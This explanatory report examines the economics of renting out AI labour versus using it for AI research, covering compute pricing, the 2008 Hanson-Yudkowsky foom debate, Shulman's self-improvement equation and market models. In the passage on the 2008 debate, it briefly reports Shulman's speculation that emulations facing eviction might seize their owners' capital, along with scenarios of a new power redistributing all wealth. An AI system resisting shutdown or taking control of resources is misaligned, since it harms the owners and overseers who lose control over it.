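# Would profit push AI workers into AI research? The economics of renting out AI labour

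## What it means to rent out AI labour

AI labour is the work done by running copies of a trained AI system, such as answering customers, writing software, reviewing contracts or testing ideas for the next AI system. One can measure it by the work delivered or by the computing power it takes. A company that controls such a system and the computers it runs on can sell the labour to outsiders or keep it for its own projects. Those projects can include AI research, meaning any work that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train and run. Because this research makes AI labour cheaper and more skilful, the choice between selling the labour and using it for research affects how fast AI improves.

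### A workforce limited by chips

A law firm that wants a second tax lawyer has to find another person who spent years becoming one. An AI model is trained once, and its owner can then copy its weights (the file of numbers that training produces) for next to nothing. *AI and the Economy* (2026) calls the result "synthetic labor". Companies can own and accumulate it like machinery, but it does cognitive work that they used to hire people for.

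*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) separates the cost of developing a model from the cost of using it. Development is a sunk cost, which the developer spreads over every later deployment. Inference, the running of a trained model, costs money each time, as do integration, maintenance and oversight. At its simplest, the average cost of one AI worker is F/n + m, where F is the development cost, n is the number of workers deployed and m is the cost of keeping one of them running. If F is $1 billion, the development cost per worker falls from $1 million with a thousand workers to $1,000 with a million. At that scale, m matters most. For one more copy of a worker already in use, m is mostly the cost of compute, the chips and data-centre capacity on which AI systems train and run.

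An owner with C units of compute, whose AI workers use c units each, can run C/c workers at once. Doubling the number of chips doubles the number of workers, and so does a software improvement that halves c. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, pointed out in October 2025 that companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, and some have, whereas the human population can't double that fast. This difference matters only for tasks that AI systems can do, so Epoch AI limited its count of "digital workers" to those tasks.

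Chip time is a real cost for a company running an AI model, because the seconds that go to one customer cannot go to another, and in 2026 chip time has been in short supply. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) puts the cost of one more machine-generated output at very low and sometimes near zero, which is fair compared with a human wage but misleading for the company. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) compared the search for rentable AI chips early in the year to booking seats on the last flight out. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, raised the price of reserved AI chips by about 20% from July 1, its second rise of the year, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). The cloud company CoreWeave asks $64.56 an hour for a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips,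 up from $49.24 on an earlier price list, *Instance Pricing*. The H100 came out in 2022, and hardware of that age normally gets cheaper to rent.

A copy also draws no salary. The money it earns goes to whoever controls the model and the compute. That owner can ordinarily move a copy from a help desk to a research project by changing its instructions, a freedom no employer has with human workers.

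### Four uses for the same compute

The important decision-maker here is the compute owner, meaning the firm or state that controls how a stock of compute is used, whether it owns or leases the chips. It can use the compute in four main ways. It can run the model to answer requests from paying customers. It can run AI researchers, which may be the same model on the same chips, but proposing ideas and writing code for the owner. It can run experiments to test those ideas, often by training small models and comparing the results. And it can carry out a final training run, the long computation that produces the model it will release.

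AI researchers may need little compute to come up with an idea but a great deal to test it, though people tend to group the researchers and their experiments together. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2027 a leading AI company would use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. A further 20% would go to synthetic data, which models generate to train later models. This use doesn't fit neatly under any of the four headings.

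Final training runs can be a small part of the cost of developing AI models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final training runs for its released models.

Compute spent on one of these uses can't be spent on the others. Its opportunity cost is what it would have earned in its best alternative use. This applies even to chips a company bought years ago, because the company could have rented them out or sold the work they do. But compute isn't perfectly interchangeable between uses. A large training run needs many closely connected chips for weeks, whereas customers' requests rise and fall through the day, so a few hours of spare capacity at night suit small experiments much better than a final training run.

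### Who owns, who develops and who pays

In this market, a chip owner holds the hardware, a model developer trains the AI system, and a customer pays for the work. One firm can be all three. Meta, for instance, owns most of its data centres, though it is leasing more, as Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* explained in May 2026. In their large partnership deals, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly reserve chip capacity, networking and storage in buildings that others own.

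Competitors also rent computing capacity to each other. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, has overhauled its business to rent out some of its data-centre capacity, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Google among the tenants. Once Anthropic has the capacity, it normally chooses whether to serve customers or run experiments with it. For this report's purposes, Anthropic is therefore the compute owner, even though SpaceX owns the chips.

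OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to the same Epoch AI analysis. But Epoch AI estimated that even OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Other organisations therefore decide how most AI chips are used, and many of them have no frontier model to improve.

### Four ways to buy the work

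The most direct way to buy AI labour is by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* prices the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. OpenAI's enterprise rate card lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, $2 and $10 for the lesser GPT-6.2 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for the small GPT-6 Luna.

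A job in which the model reads two million tokens of documents and writes 200,000 tokens of analysis would cost $24 on Fable or Astra, $6 on Sol and 30 cents on Luna. These figures use full list prices, with no discount for text the system has already processed. In practice, the models won't all use the same number of tokens. OpenAI notes that asking a model to reason harder doesn't change its price per token but can raise the total, because the model may write more. The buyer pays for that extra reasoning whether or not it helps. Anthropic also charges double for a mode that runs Fable up to 2.5 times as fast.

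A subscription charges a monthly fee for usage up to a cap, instead of charging by the amount used. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, each with its own usage allowance. Subscribers can buy credits for some kinds of work beyond that allowance. Anthropic describes its personal plans as multiples of a weekly limit, with Max allowing five times the usage of Pro and Ultra ten times. A fixed fee is a poor guide to the price of the labour, because the seller can change how much usage it buys. OpenAI did this in autumn 2026, when it reopened the $200 plan to new subscribers with a smaller allowance at the same price. It explained that its models had become more efficient, and it let existing subscribers keep the old allowance only until October 29.

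Some sellers charge for a finished task instead. Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, costs 99 cents per "outcome", according to Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent*. The buyer pays nothing when Fin passes a conversation to human staff without an outcome. Qualifying a sales prospect, which is presumably worth more to the buyer, costs $9.99. With this pricing, the seller bears the risk of wasted compute. At Fable's list price, 99 cents would buy fewer than 25,000 tokens of output, so a seller using a model that expensive would lose money on any conversation that used more than that. Somebody also has to define "finished". A Fin conversation counts as resolved if the person requests no further help after the last answer, which includes people who gave up as well as people whose problem went away.

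The last option is to rent chips and run an open-weight model on them, without going through the model's developer. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download. CoreWeave's on-demand rate works out to $8.07 an hour for each H100 and $14.38 for each of the newer B200s. Its spot rate, for capacity without a long-term commitment, is about $2.78 and $5.01. The renter pays by the hour whether the chips are busy or idle, so the cost of a unit of AI labour depends on how fully the renter uses them.

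These rents also give a rough estimate of the opportunity cost of using chips for research. A company that uses 1,000 H100s for a week of experiments gives up 168,000 chip-hours, worth about $1.36 million at CoreWeave's on-demand rate or about $470,000 at the spot rate. If the company could have earned more by selling tokens from the same chips, the opportunity cost is higher. To justify the compute, the research has to be worth more than the company gives up.

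### What AI researchers do all day

AI research involves many kinds of work besides coming up with ideas about algorithms. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho set out to list them in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's closest entry to AI researcher includes the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anyone who works with computers.

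Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run", for example, covers watching training and evaluation runs and rescuing them when something goes wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working and in use, and keeping the service that customers use stable and fast.

That last item makes it harder to separate research from sales. An AI worker that keeps the public service running is doing AI R&D by this list, but it is also helping to sell AI labour. Similarly, when an engineer gets more use out of each chip, the saved compute can go to customers or to experiments. So a company that reports "AI doing AI research" might mean that AI systems choose the next research direction or that they restart failed servers. Both count as AI R&D here, but they would probably affect the pace of progress very differently.

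Each task also has a score from 0 to 5 for how far current AI has automated it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the work while a human directs and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request and a human supervises. At 5, AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the scores are subjective and that the list follows the way humans work now. AIs doing research may not need a memo summing up their findings, for example, and they might make progress in ways that look nothing like present research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

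### Three separate questions

Arguments about AI labour and AI research often conflate three questions: whether profit steers AI labour into AI research, whether more AI labour in research would speed up AI progress, and whether the AI systems themselves come to want to do that research. Answering yes to one does not settle the other two.

To judge whether research is profitable, the compute owner compares what the research will earn it with the opportunity cost of the compute. Those earnings depend partly on the capture share, the part of an innovation's value that the firm paying for it keeps. The capture share can be small because, as Epoch AI points out, a rival that learns what worked may be able to reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost. Research could therefore transform the field and still be a bad investment for the company that did it.

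Whether extra AI researchers would speed up progress depends on how research works. A thousand of them sharing one small cluster might spend most of their time waiting for results. A company can also make a lot of money from research that barely advances AI. By Epoch AI's estimate, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. A technique that cut this spending by one per cent would save the company about $400 million a year without making AI advance noticeably faster.

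An AI system's own aims are whatever training and use leave it with. A copy may do AI research for months because its owner assigned the work, without having any preference for it. Another could conceivably have picked up a drive to improve AI while its owner rents it out to answer billing complaints. Telling which of these describes a real system takes evidence about how it behaves, especially when it has some choice over its work, and that evidence can't be found in price lists.

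## The 2008 dispute: sell the workers or have them improve themselves

People were arguing about whether to sell copyable workers or use them for research well before anyone could rent one. In November 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated on a blog whether a machine intelligence could improve itself fast enough to outpace everyone else, which they called "foom". Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with many of the participants' comments.

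The workers in this part of the debate were emulations, hypothetical software copies of particular human brains. This makes the economics easier to analyse, because a faithful copy of a good engineer is assumed to be a good engineer and needs only hardware to run on.

Hanson had posed the puzzle ten days earlier with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve its other tools. UberTool might sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson's nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart understood very early that computer tools could improve computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed.

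### Hanson's case for selling

In "Emulations Go Foom", posted on November 22, Hanson estimated that exclusive rights to an emulation costing less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. He expected dozens of groups to try to build one as soon as a 1% chance of success cost under a billion dollars, even though copycats would probably profit more than they would.

The first emulation might be very expensive to run, so the leading project would work on making it cheaper. Hanson expected savings of several orders of magnitude, mostly from many small improvements that would be easy to find at first and hard to find later. Once an emulation cost much less than the wages of some profession, adjusted for its speed, some project would start selling emulations. Selling might leak more of the design to rivals, but "the vast revenue would likely be irresistible".

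Hanson didn't expect the money to come quickly, because regulators might take months or years to approve the product and customers would have to reorganise their work around it. He also found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead of its competitors. He thought the first project to build an emulation might not be the first to sell one or to make one really cheap.

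Hanson did expect emulations to do research. In his scenario, owners assign their faster emulations to priority projects, such as improving emulations and designing better chips. But many owners do this at once, in an economy that already buys and sells emulated labour, and what one owner learns soon reaches the others.

### Shulman's reply

Shulman answered the same day with *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. By the time Hanson's project begins to sell, he argued, it can run an emulation for much less than the wages the emulation would earn. To improve the design further, the project needs engineers who know it, and its own copies are now cheaper than outside staff. The project can also run a copy at high speed while it studies an unfamiliar field, then duplicate the trained copy many times. Hardware then becomes the limit instead of the supply of experts.

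Shulman supposed that a few thousand human researchers had been making good progress up to that point. A government that gave the project a large share of its country's server farms could run many millions of copies in real time, most of them better than the average human on the original staff.

Without government backing, the project could pay for its hardware by selling services. Shulman suggested music, computer games and books, which it could sell through a website without saying who had made them. The income would cover the cost of running the emulations, and the rest would pay for research to improve them, which was the main purpose of the sales. This was also an answer to Hanson's expectation of slow sales, since somebody buying a novel online doesn't have to reorganise an office around it. The emulations would never leave the project's own machines, so rivals couldn't steal them from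 a customer.

### An argument about opportunity cost

Hanson thought this was a basic economic mistake. He argued that a firm selling something for more than it costs to make can afford to invest in research, but so can anyone else with money. Yudkowsky replied that whoever has the cheapest emulations also gets the cheapest research, because they get their researchers at wholesale prices while everyone else pays retail, and that this advantage keeps growing. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost.

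Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20 an hour to run, which is Yudkowsky's wholesale price, and a customer would pay $90. The project then gives up $90 for every hour it keeps the engineer for its own research, so that research has to be worth at least $90 an hour, just as it would for an outside buyer. Hanson added that if firms gained much by buying from themselves, they would form large cooperatives to do so, whereas real conglomerates usually become more efficient when broken up.

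Hanson was right about the accounting, but research might still be worth more than the $90. Shulman pointed out that intellectual property rights are insecure, so a project that sold its technology would lose sole control of it and face competition. If the project waited and improved the design in private, it could hugely increase the value of what it owned. This is a better argument than the one about wholesale prices, because Hanson's $90 leaves out the value that a sale would destroy.

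The argument also has a gap, which Yudkowsky pointed to without meaning to help the other side. Many software companies sell services while keeping their source code private. If a project can sell its emulations' work without revealing how it makes them, it can earn the revenue and keep its lead. Shulman's plan to sell novels and games depends on this. The remaining disagreement is narrower. It concerns whether a firm that already sells some of its workers' labour and uses some to improve them should use its next server for sales or for improvement.

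Miller, also an economist, doubted that the leader's revenue would even give it a financial advantage. He argued that a rival with a worse design could borrow as much as it wanted if investors expected it to profit in the long run. Shulman agreed only where lenders could trust that someone would enforce their contracts. He thought that after a successful burst of self-improvement, creditors would have to rely on the debtor's honour.

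### Shulman's equation

Shulman described the research loop with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of standard researcher-years that have gone into improving emulations so far. The hardware, h, is the amount of computing equipment the project has, which he treated as fixed in the short run. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on s. Knowledge then grows at the rate

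ds/dt = h × e(s)

With 1,000 units of hardware and two researchers on each, the project adds 2,000 researcher-years of work every year. If that work makes emulations need less hardware, the same 1,000 units can run more researchers the next year.

Shulman concluded from this that steady doubling requires a very specific relation between e and s, which differs for each amount of hardware. With much less hardware, improvement would become very slow. With ten times more, there would be "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". One reader of *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* wasn't sure how to interpret this and asked if someone could explain it with equations.

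Shulman gave no formula for e. A simple one to try is e = k s^a, where k is a constant and a measures how strongly past research raises efficiency. If a is 2, for example, a 1% increase in s raises e by about 2%. The yearly growth rate of knowledge, as a fraction of what the project already has, is then

(ds/dt)/s = h k s^(a−1)

If a is below 1, this rate falls as s rises, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If a is 1, s drops out of the right-hand side and knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If a is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before, and s reaches infinity after a finite time, s₀^(1−a) / ((a−1)hk), where s₀ is the starting stock. No real project gets to infinity, so something the equation leaves out would have to stop the acceleration. Until then, it needs no extra people or chips from outside.

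Each doubling of s takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the previous one. Starting from a first doubling of 12 months, the three cases look like this:

| Value of a | First four doublings of s | The same doublings with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24 and 34 months | 1.2, 1.7, 2.4 and 3.4 months |
| 1 | 12 months each | 1.2 months each |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months | 1.2, 0.85, 0.6 and 0.42 months |

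When a is 1.5, knowledge becomes infinite after about 41 months on the original hardware and after about four months with ten times as much. When a is 0.5, it never becomes infinite, however much hardware the project has. Multiplying h by ten divides every waiting time by ten but doesn't change a. The same goes for any other formula in which e depends only on s, because h affects how fast the project moves along the path but not the path's shape.

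So Shulman's claim about hardware is wrong if "explosion" means growth that keeps speeding up. He was right that each value of h needs a different function if the doublings must keep to a fixed schedule, such as once a year, because that schedule determines h times k. But adding a fixed amount of hardware can't turn a project's slowing progress into an explosion. If a is 0.5 and the project gets ten times the hardware, it has a burst of quick doublings, but by the eighth, about two and a half years in, each one takes more than a year again.

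A burst could still decide a race, even if progress slowed throughout. If the leader has about a year, as Hanson guesses, and a is 0.5, the project would raise e by about 40% in that year on its original hardware, or fivefold with ten times the hardware. With the extra hardware, it would become a much cheaper competitor to its rivals.

One way to rescue more of what Shulman wanted is to put the human researchers back in. A small stock of hardware adds little to the work of a few thousand people, so the feedback from better software would barely show. A large stock adds far more than those people do, so the feedback would dominate. This seems close to his remark that the return on software improvements scales with the hardware base. It doesn't rescue the explosion, which still needs *a* to be above 1.

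The other is to let h grow. Suppose the project's hardware rises in proportion to s^b, because better emulations bring in more revenue or design better chips. Growth then speeds up whenever a + b is above 1, even if a alone is below it. In that case, selling labour could turn slowing progress into an explosion. This counts against treating sales and self-improvement as rivals, and it fits Shulman's plan to use sales to fund self-improvement.

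### If the profits might be worthless

Shulman had a more basic objection to Hanson's claim that the revenue would be irresistible. He argued that a chief executive has little profit motive to release emulations if their release is likely to upset the economic system needed to spend the profits. He expected such an upheaval, with wages falling below what humans need to live on and the military balance between countries breaking down. The next day he added that emulations facing eviction might seize their owners' capital. He also thought no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands.

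Hanson told Shulman that his comments "sound like crazy paranoid rants". He argued that emulations would displace competitors through lower costs, as most new technologies do, and that firms and nations would adopt them because it was profitable. He thought talk of extinction made sense only if one had already assumed a war. Yudkowsky replied that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed, and took this to mean that most fooms would be slow.

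Shulman's point about the chief executive is sound, but it doesn't favour research over sales. If money is about to lose its value, private research that pays off in money is just as pointless. The executive would have to choose for other reasons, such as staying alive or controlling what comes next. Competition weakens the point further, because an executive who expects a rival to sell within the year can't prevent the upheaval by holding back, and may as well take the revenue and buy something that will keep its value.

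Miller was less sure that profit would matter even at the start. In *Billion Dollar Bots*, which he posted on the same day as the other two, he imagines a group with $300 million that rents off-peak computing instead of buying a computer, which gets it roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for 1,000 hours. Its emulation thinks at a tenth of human speed, so each hour of human-speed thought costs $3 million. At that price, it is useless both as a product and for research. Miller expected people to build it anyway, for the prestige and a place in history.

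The cost would have to halve about fifteen times to fall from $3 million an hour to $100. That would take thirty years if hardware costs halved every two years and nobody improved the software, though the easy savings Hanson expected could make the wait much shorter. During that time, everyone would see cheap emulations coming. Miller predicted that governments would spend trillions racing to develop them first and would take risks with safety to win. If he was right, the leading project would have little chance of quietly choosing between customers and research, because its government would already be involved.

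Miller returned to the possibility of money becoming worthless in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), which considers a firm trying to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI). The firm might fail, make its investors trillions, or cause changes so drastic that money lost its value, either because everyone was dead or because some new power had redistributed all wealth. Investors have no financial reason to care about the last outcome, because the money they would have kept by not investing would also become worthless.

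This can badly distort the firm's choices. Suppose one design has a 20% chance of making $1 trillion and otherwise fails harmlessly. A second has a 15% chance of making $1 trillion, a 35% chance of failing harmlessly and a 50% chance of destroying the value of money and much else. Investors who ignore the outcomes where money is worthless would give the second design a 30% chance of success (15 in 50), so they would value it at $300 billion and the first at $200 billion. Miller argued that such a firm might even deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework for building friendly AGI.

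In a comment in the same volume, Hanson called Miller's argument true but only as useful as its assumptions, which he found extreme. Miller had imagined one public firm building the whole system at once and remaking the world overnight. Hanson also thought private firms were more likely to attempt such a project. By his figures, a controlling shareholder manages 83.2% of private firms in the United States, and such an owner would probably think about what happens if money becomes worthless. That helps only if the owner dislikes the outcome, and one who expected to end up in charge might prefer the second design.

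Miller accepted that much of his analysis depended on how fast AI would improve. In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he said the analysis becomes worthless for anybody who gives a low enough probability to a foom, in which an AGI goes from human level to orders of magnitude smarter within days. He saw a significant chance of this. Hanson, in *Miller's Singularity Rising*, a review of Miller's book on the subject, couldn't see how Miller's arguments implied that one AI would outgrow the rest of the world in weeks. Neither had much evidence about the speed, which *a* in Shulman's equation was supposed to capture.

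### Shulman's version of 2023

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman applied the argument to machine-learning systems and gave some numbers. He now expected AI systems to be used wherever the returns were highest, and he thought these would at first be especially high in software research. A new chip design takes months to yield its first chips and doesn't improve existing ones, whereas better software can run immediately on every chip the owner already has.

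He thought the process could start with AI systems less capable than a human emulation. He looked for the point where they contributed about as much as the human researchers, raising the researchers' output by 50 or 100%. In 2023 they were well short of that. Researchers at the leading companies told him that AI wasn't helping them much with the work they knew best.

By Shulman's estimate, software progress was then doubling effective computing power about every eight months, and each doubling might take 25 to 35% more effort than the last. In the 2008 equation, that means a is between about 2.3 and 3.1, far into the explosive range. If AI systems did all the research, each doubling of efficiency would double the research force, while the next doubling would take only 1.25 to 1.35 times as much effort. An eight-month doubling would be followed by one of a little over five months, and later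 doublings would keep getting shorter.

Shulman's best data came from chips. Over a period when computing power per dollar rose a millionfold, the labour needed to keep improving it rose 18-fold. That is about twenty doublings of output for just over four doublings of labour. Software could easily behave differently, and Patel pressed him on whether a few exceptional people had made most of the progress. Shulman accepted that bottlenecks were real, and added that some of what looks like software progress comes from having more compute for experiments and larger models, which a company with fixed hardware wouldn't get. Researchers have since made other estimates of the loop, not all of which agree with his.

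By this time the choice between selling and improving had become less stark. Shulman pictured a very large company or group of companies, probably with government supervision, whose AI systems did customers' jobs and internal research in the same cloud. But one of his figures makes Hanson's old objection more pressing. To explain why companies would pay to have chip factories built faster, he suggested that a future AI chip, doing the work of several of the best human engineers, might generate close to $10 million a year. An owner who kept that chip for research would give up that income, which comes to more than $1,100 an hour. For comparison, CoreWeave currently charges about $8 for an hour of an H100.

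### What both sides assumed

Hanson and Shulman disagreed about a technology that didn't exist, so they had to assume a great deal. Some of it is now open to evidence:

- AI labour sells for something near a human wage even when its owner can run millions of copies. Hanson's revenue depends on this, and so does the cost of holding workers back for research.
- The firm that pays for research keeps enough of its value to make up for the lost sales. Shulman got this by giving the leader a monopoly on the design.
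- More researchers are enough to speed up progress. Shulman's equation uses all the hardware to run researchers and none to test their ideas, and it gives an explosion on fixed hardware only if a is above 1.
- A firm can sell the work without leaking the design, or else it can't. Shulman needed the first to fund his project and the second to explain why it would hold its technology back.
- The owner is free to choose, wants money, and has workers who do whatever job it gives them.

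## How a rental market sets the price and picks the work

Hanson assumed that AI labour can keep selling for close to a human wage. Whether it can depends on who else wants the hardware and how quickly builders can supply more of it. Those two factors also determine how much AI labour goes into AI research, so this section starts with a simple rental market in which anyone with money can bid for compute.

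### Why every use pays the same price

Suppose many owners rent out identical units of compute. A law firm would pay $3 an hour for one more unit, and an AI lab would pay $5. Owners renting to the law firm can earn more from the lab, so they move their units there. As the lab gets more units, it starts on less promising experiments. The law firm, with fewer units, drops its least valuable work. Units stop moving when one more is worth the same to both, say $4 an hour, and both then pay that price.

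Labs therefore rent AI labour for research up to the point where the last unit is worth the rental price to them. A lab's best experiment might be worth a thousand times the rent, but that is no reason to give the lab another unit if it would use that unit for an experiment worth $2.

The market has no built-in push toward research. An owner who only rents out compute earns the same $4 whether the tenant reviews contracts or trains models. Research gets compute because somebody expects to earn something from it, and a bidder who can capture only a small share of the research's value will bid much less than it is worth to the world. Because bids depend on expected earnings, investors who overestimate the value of research can still direct compute to it until they run out of money or give up.

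### An example with 100 units

In an example economy with 100 units of compute, customers spend 100 in total on AI labour, whatever the price. If research takes T units, customers share the other 100 − T and pay 100/(100 − T) per unit.

Research with T units is worth 300 ln(1 + T) to the people bidding for it. The natural logarithm, ln, builds in diminishing returns. The first unit of research is worth about 208, and the fiftieth is worth about 6. The value of a little more research is the slope of this curve, 300/(1 + T), and the market settles where that equals the price customers pay:

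300/(1 + T) = 100/(100 − T)

Multiplying out gives 30,000 − 300T = 100 + 100T, so T is 74.75 and the price is 100/25.25, or about 3.96. Without research bidders, customers would rent all 100 units at a price of 1. When they have to compete with research bidders, customers still spend 100 but get only about a quarter of the labour. The research bidders pay 296 for labour worth about 1,298 to them, and the compute owners' income rises from 100 to 396.

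The 300 is arbitrary. If v stands in its place, research gets 100(v − 1)/(v + 100) units whenever v is above 1, and nothing otherwise:

| v, the scale of what bidders expect from research | Units for research | Units for customers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 91.8 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 1.98 |
| 300 | 74.75 | 25.25 | 3.96 |
| 1,000 | 90.8 | 9.2 | 10.89 |

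The same market can therefore put nearly all AI labour into research, or none. Predicting that profit will send most of it there requires an assumption about v, which the market's rules don't help to establish.

The amount of compute has little effect on how it is split between research and customers. With 200 units and v at 300, research still takes about three quarters of them (149.75), and the price halves to 1.99. If builders could supply any number of units at a cost of 1 each, the price would be 1 and research would take 299 units. Customers would have their original 100 back, so research takes labour away from them only while compute is scarce.

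### Hanson's wage for a worker that can be copied

Hanson's later account of wages starts from hardware that builders can supply quickly. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he explained what happens to the pay of emulations, or "ems", once people can make many computers to run them. The wage for each type of job falls to

wage = r + D/N + x

Here r is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one worker, D is the cost of training a worker for that job, and N is the number of trained copies. The last term, x, is the extra payoff needed for two productive ems to compete for the same type of job. Without it, nobody would pay to train a second em, because competition would eliminate the profit.

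Suppose the hardware to run one copy of an AI costs $2 an hour, and training the AI to be a good patent lawyer costs $10 million. If 10,000 copies each work 5,000 hours before their knowledge is out of date, training adds 20 cents an hour. If there is only enough work for ten copies, it adds $200 an hour. So AI labour for common jobs rents for little more than the hardware, while labour for a rare speciality can stay expensive even though copying the AI is free.

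The formula assumes that copying costs almost nothing and that at least two suppliers compete for each job. Hanson also assumed light regulation, because he found that case easier to analyse and expected places with strict rules to lose business. He didn't need to assume anything about who owns the workers. Supply and demand set the wage, so an em owned by someone else would earn the same as a self-employed one.

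This changes the 2008 argument about opportunity cost. The engineer in that example cost $20 an hour to run and brought in $90. With competing suppliers and plenty of hardware, the price falls toward $20, and so does the cost of keeping the engineer for research. Yudkowsky's gap between wholesale and retail closes for everybody, so the leader's rivals get cheap researchers too.

If hardware is scarce, the gap closes because bidders push up r until it equals most of what the labour earns. Hanson's formula still holds, because r is a rent and doesn't have to equal the cost of making the hardware. Shulman's $10 million chip would then rent for close to what it earns.

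### Restrepo's wage for a human

The same reasoning puts a price on human work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out what happens to wages once AI can do every job if given enough compute. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, writes the amount of each type of work done as

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute spent on that work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. A person's wage converges to A × α, where A is the price of a unit of compute. If a person can do several types of work, α refers to the one that would take the most compute to replace.

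For example, suppose an hour of an accountant's work takes three chip-hours, and a chip rents for $4 an hour. An employer won't pay the accountant more than $12 an hour. The accountant's pay won't stay at $8 either, because other employers would offer a bit more to free up three chip-hours that earn $12 elsewhere. People still earn something, even though AI could do all their work, because compute has other uses.

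Restrepo's result rests on several assumptions. Every task must have a finite α, including therapy and other work that people may want a human to do. The stock of compute must grow without limit. Markets must be competitive, and production must have constant returns to scale, so that doubling all the inputs doubles output. Some work may stay with humans because the economy can grow without more of it, and Restrepo suggests hospitality and crafts as examples. That work pays less than the compute needed to do it would cost, or else somebody would automate it.

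Under these assumptions, total wages never fall below their level before AI, but they stop growing with the economy, and almost all income ends up with the owners of compute. The proof that total wages stay above this level also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. It doesn't apply if AI and people also compete for land or energy, though Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

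In the 100-unit example, research raises the price of compute from 1 to about 4, which also makes humans about four times as expensive to replace. A boom in AI research would therefore protect the wages of people who compete with AI, at least until the research reduces α or builders catch up with demand.

Restrepo also asks how much compute an economy should give to science. This is science in general, which raises the productivity of everything else, and AI research would be only part of it. The best long-run share is

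λ = g/(βρ + (1 + β)γg)

where g is the growth rate of compute, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If compute grows 30% a year, ρ is 2% and γ is 1, the share is about 48% when β is 1 and about 24% when β is 3. An economy that starts with too little scientific knowledge should begin with a higher share.

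These are the choices of a planner who counts everybody's benefit. Firms bidding for themselves would put less compute into science if they kept only part of the value. The formula is more useful for showing that even a planner who cares about the distant future leaves a lot of compute for ordinary work. In Restrepo's model, science makes each unit of ordinary compute more productive, so science is worth little if no compute is left for ordinary work.

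### When one owner has all the compute

None of the owners so far has been large enough to affect the price. Suppose instead that one firm owns all 100 units and does its own research. When it moves a unit from customers to research, it loses the rent on that unit but can charge more for the units it still rents out, so its revenue falls by less than the price of one unit. The firm compares the value of research with this smaller loss, so it moves more units into research than competing owners would.

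In the example, the owner loses no revenue, because customers spend 100 in total however many units they get. They pay 3.96 each for 25.25 units, or 4.12 each for 24.25. If the owner leaves them a single unit, they pay 100 for it, and the research is worth about 1,382 to the owner, compared with 1,298 under competition, a gain of around 83. Customers who always spend 100 must value q units at 100 ln q plus some constant, so they lose about 323 in value when they go from 25.25 units to one. The owner would sell them even less than that, a tiny fraction of a unit, still for 100.

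This case is extreme because real customers don't spend the same amount at every price. If AI labour becomes very expensive, they can hire people, use a smaller model or leave the work undone. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The revenue a sole owner loses by withdrawing a unit is

price × (1 − 1/e)

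When spending is constant, e is 1 and the lost revenue is zero. If e is instead 2, and competing owners would still arrive at the same split and price as before, the lost revenue is half the price. A single owner would still divert a large amount of labour to research, giving it about 91 units, but would leave customers about nine, at a price of about 6.5.

Competition between even a few owners reduces it much more. An owner that makes a share s of all sales to customers loses price × (1 − s/e) on each unit it withdraws, because most of the benefit of the higher price goes to its rivals. If spending is again constant, and another unit of research is still worth 300/(1 + T) to whichever owner carries it out, research gets about 80 units with four equal owners. With ten, it gets about 77, close to the 75 under full competition.

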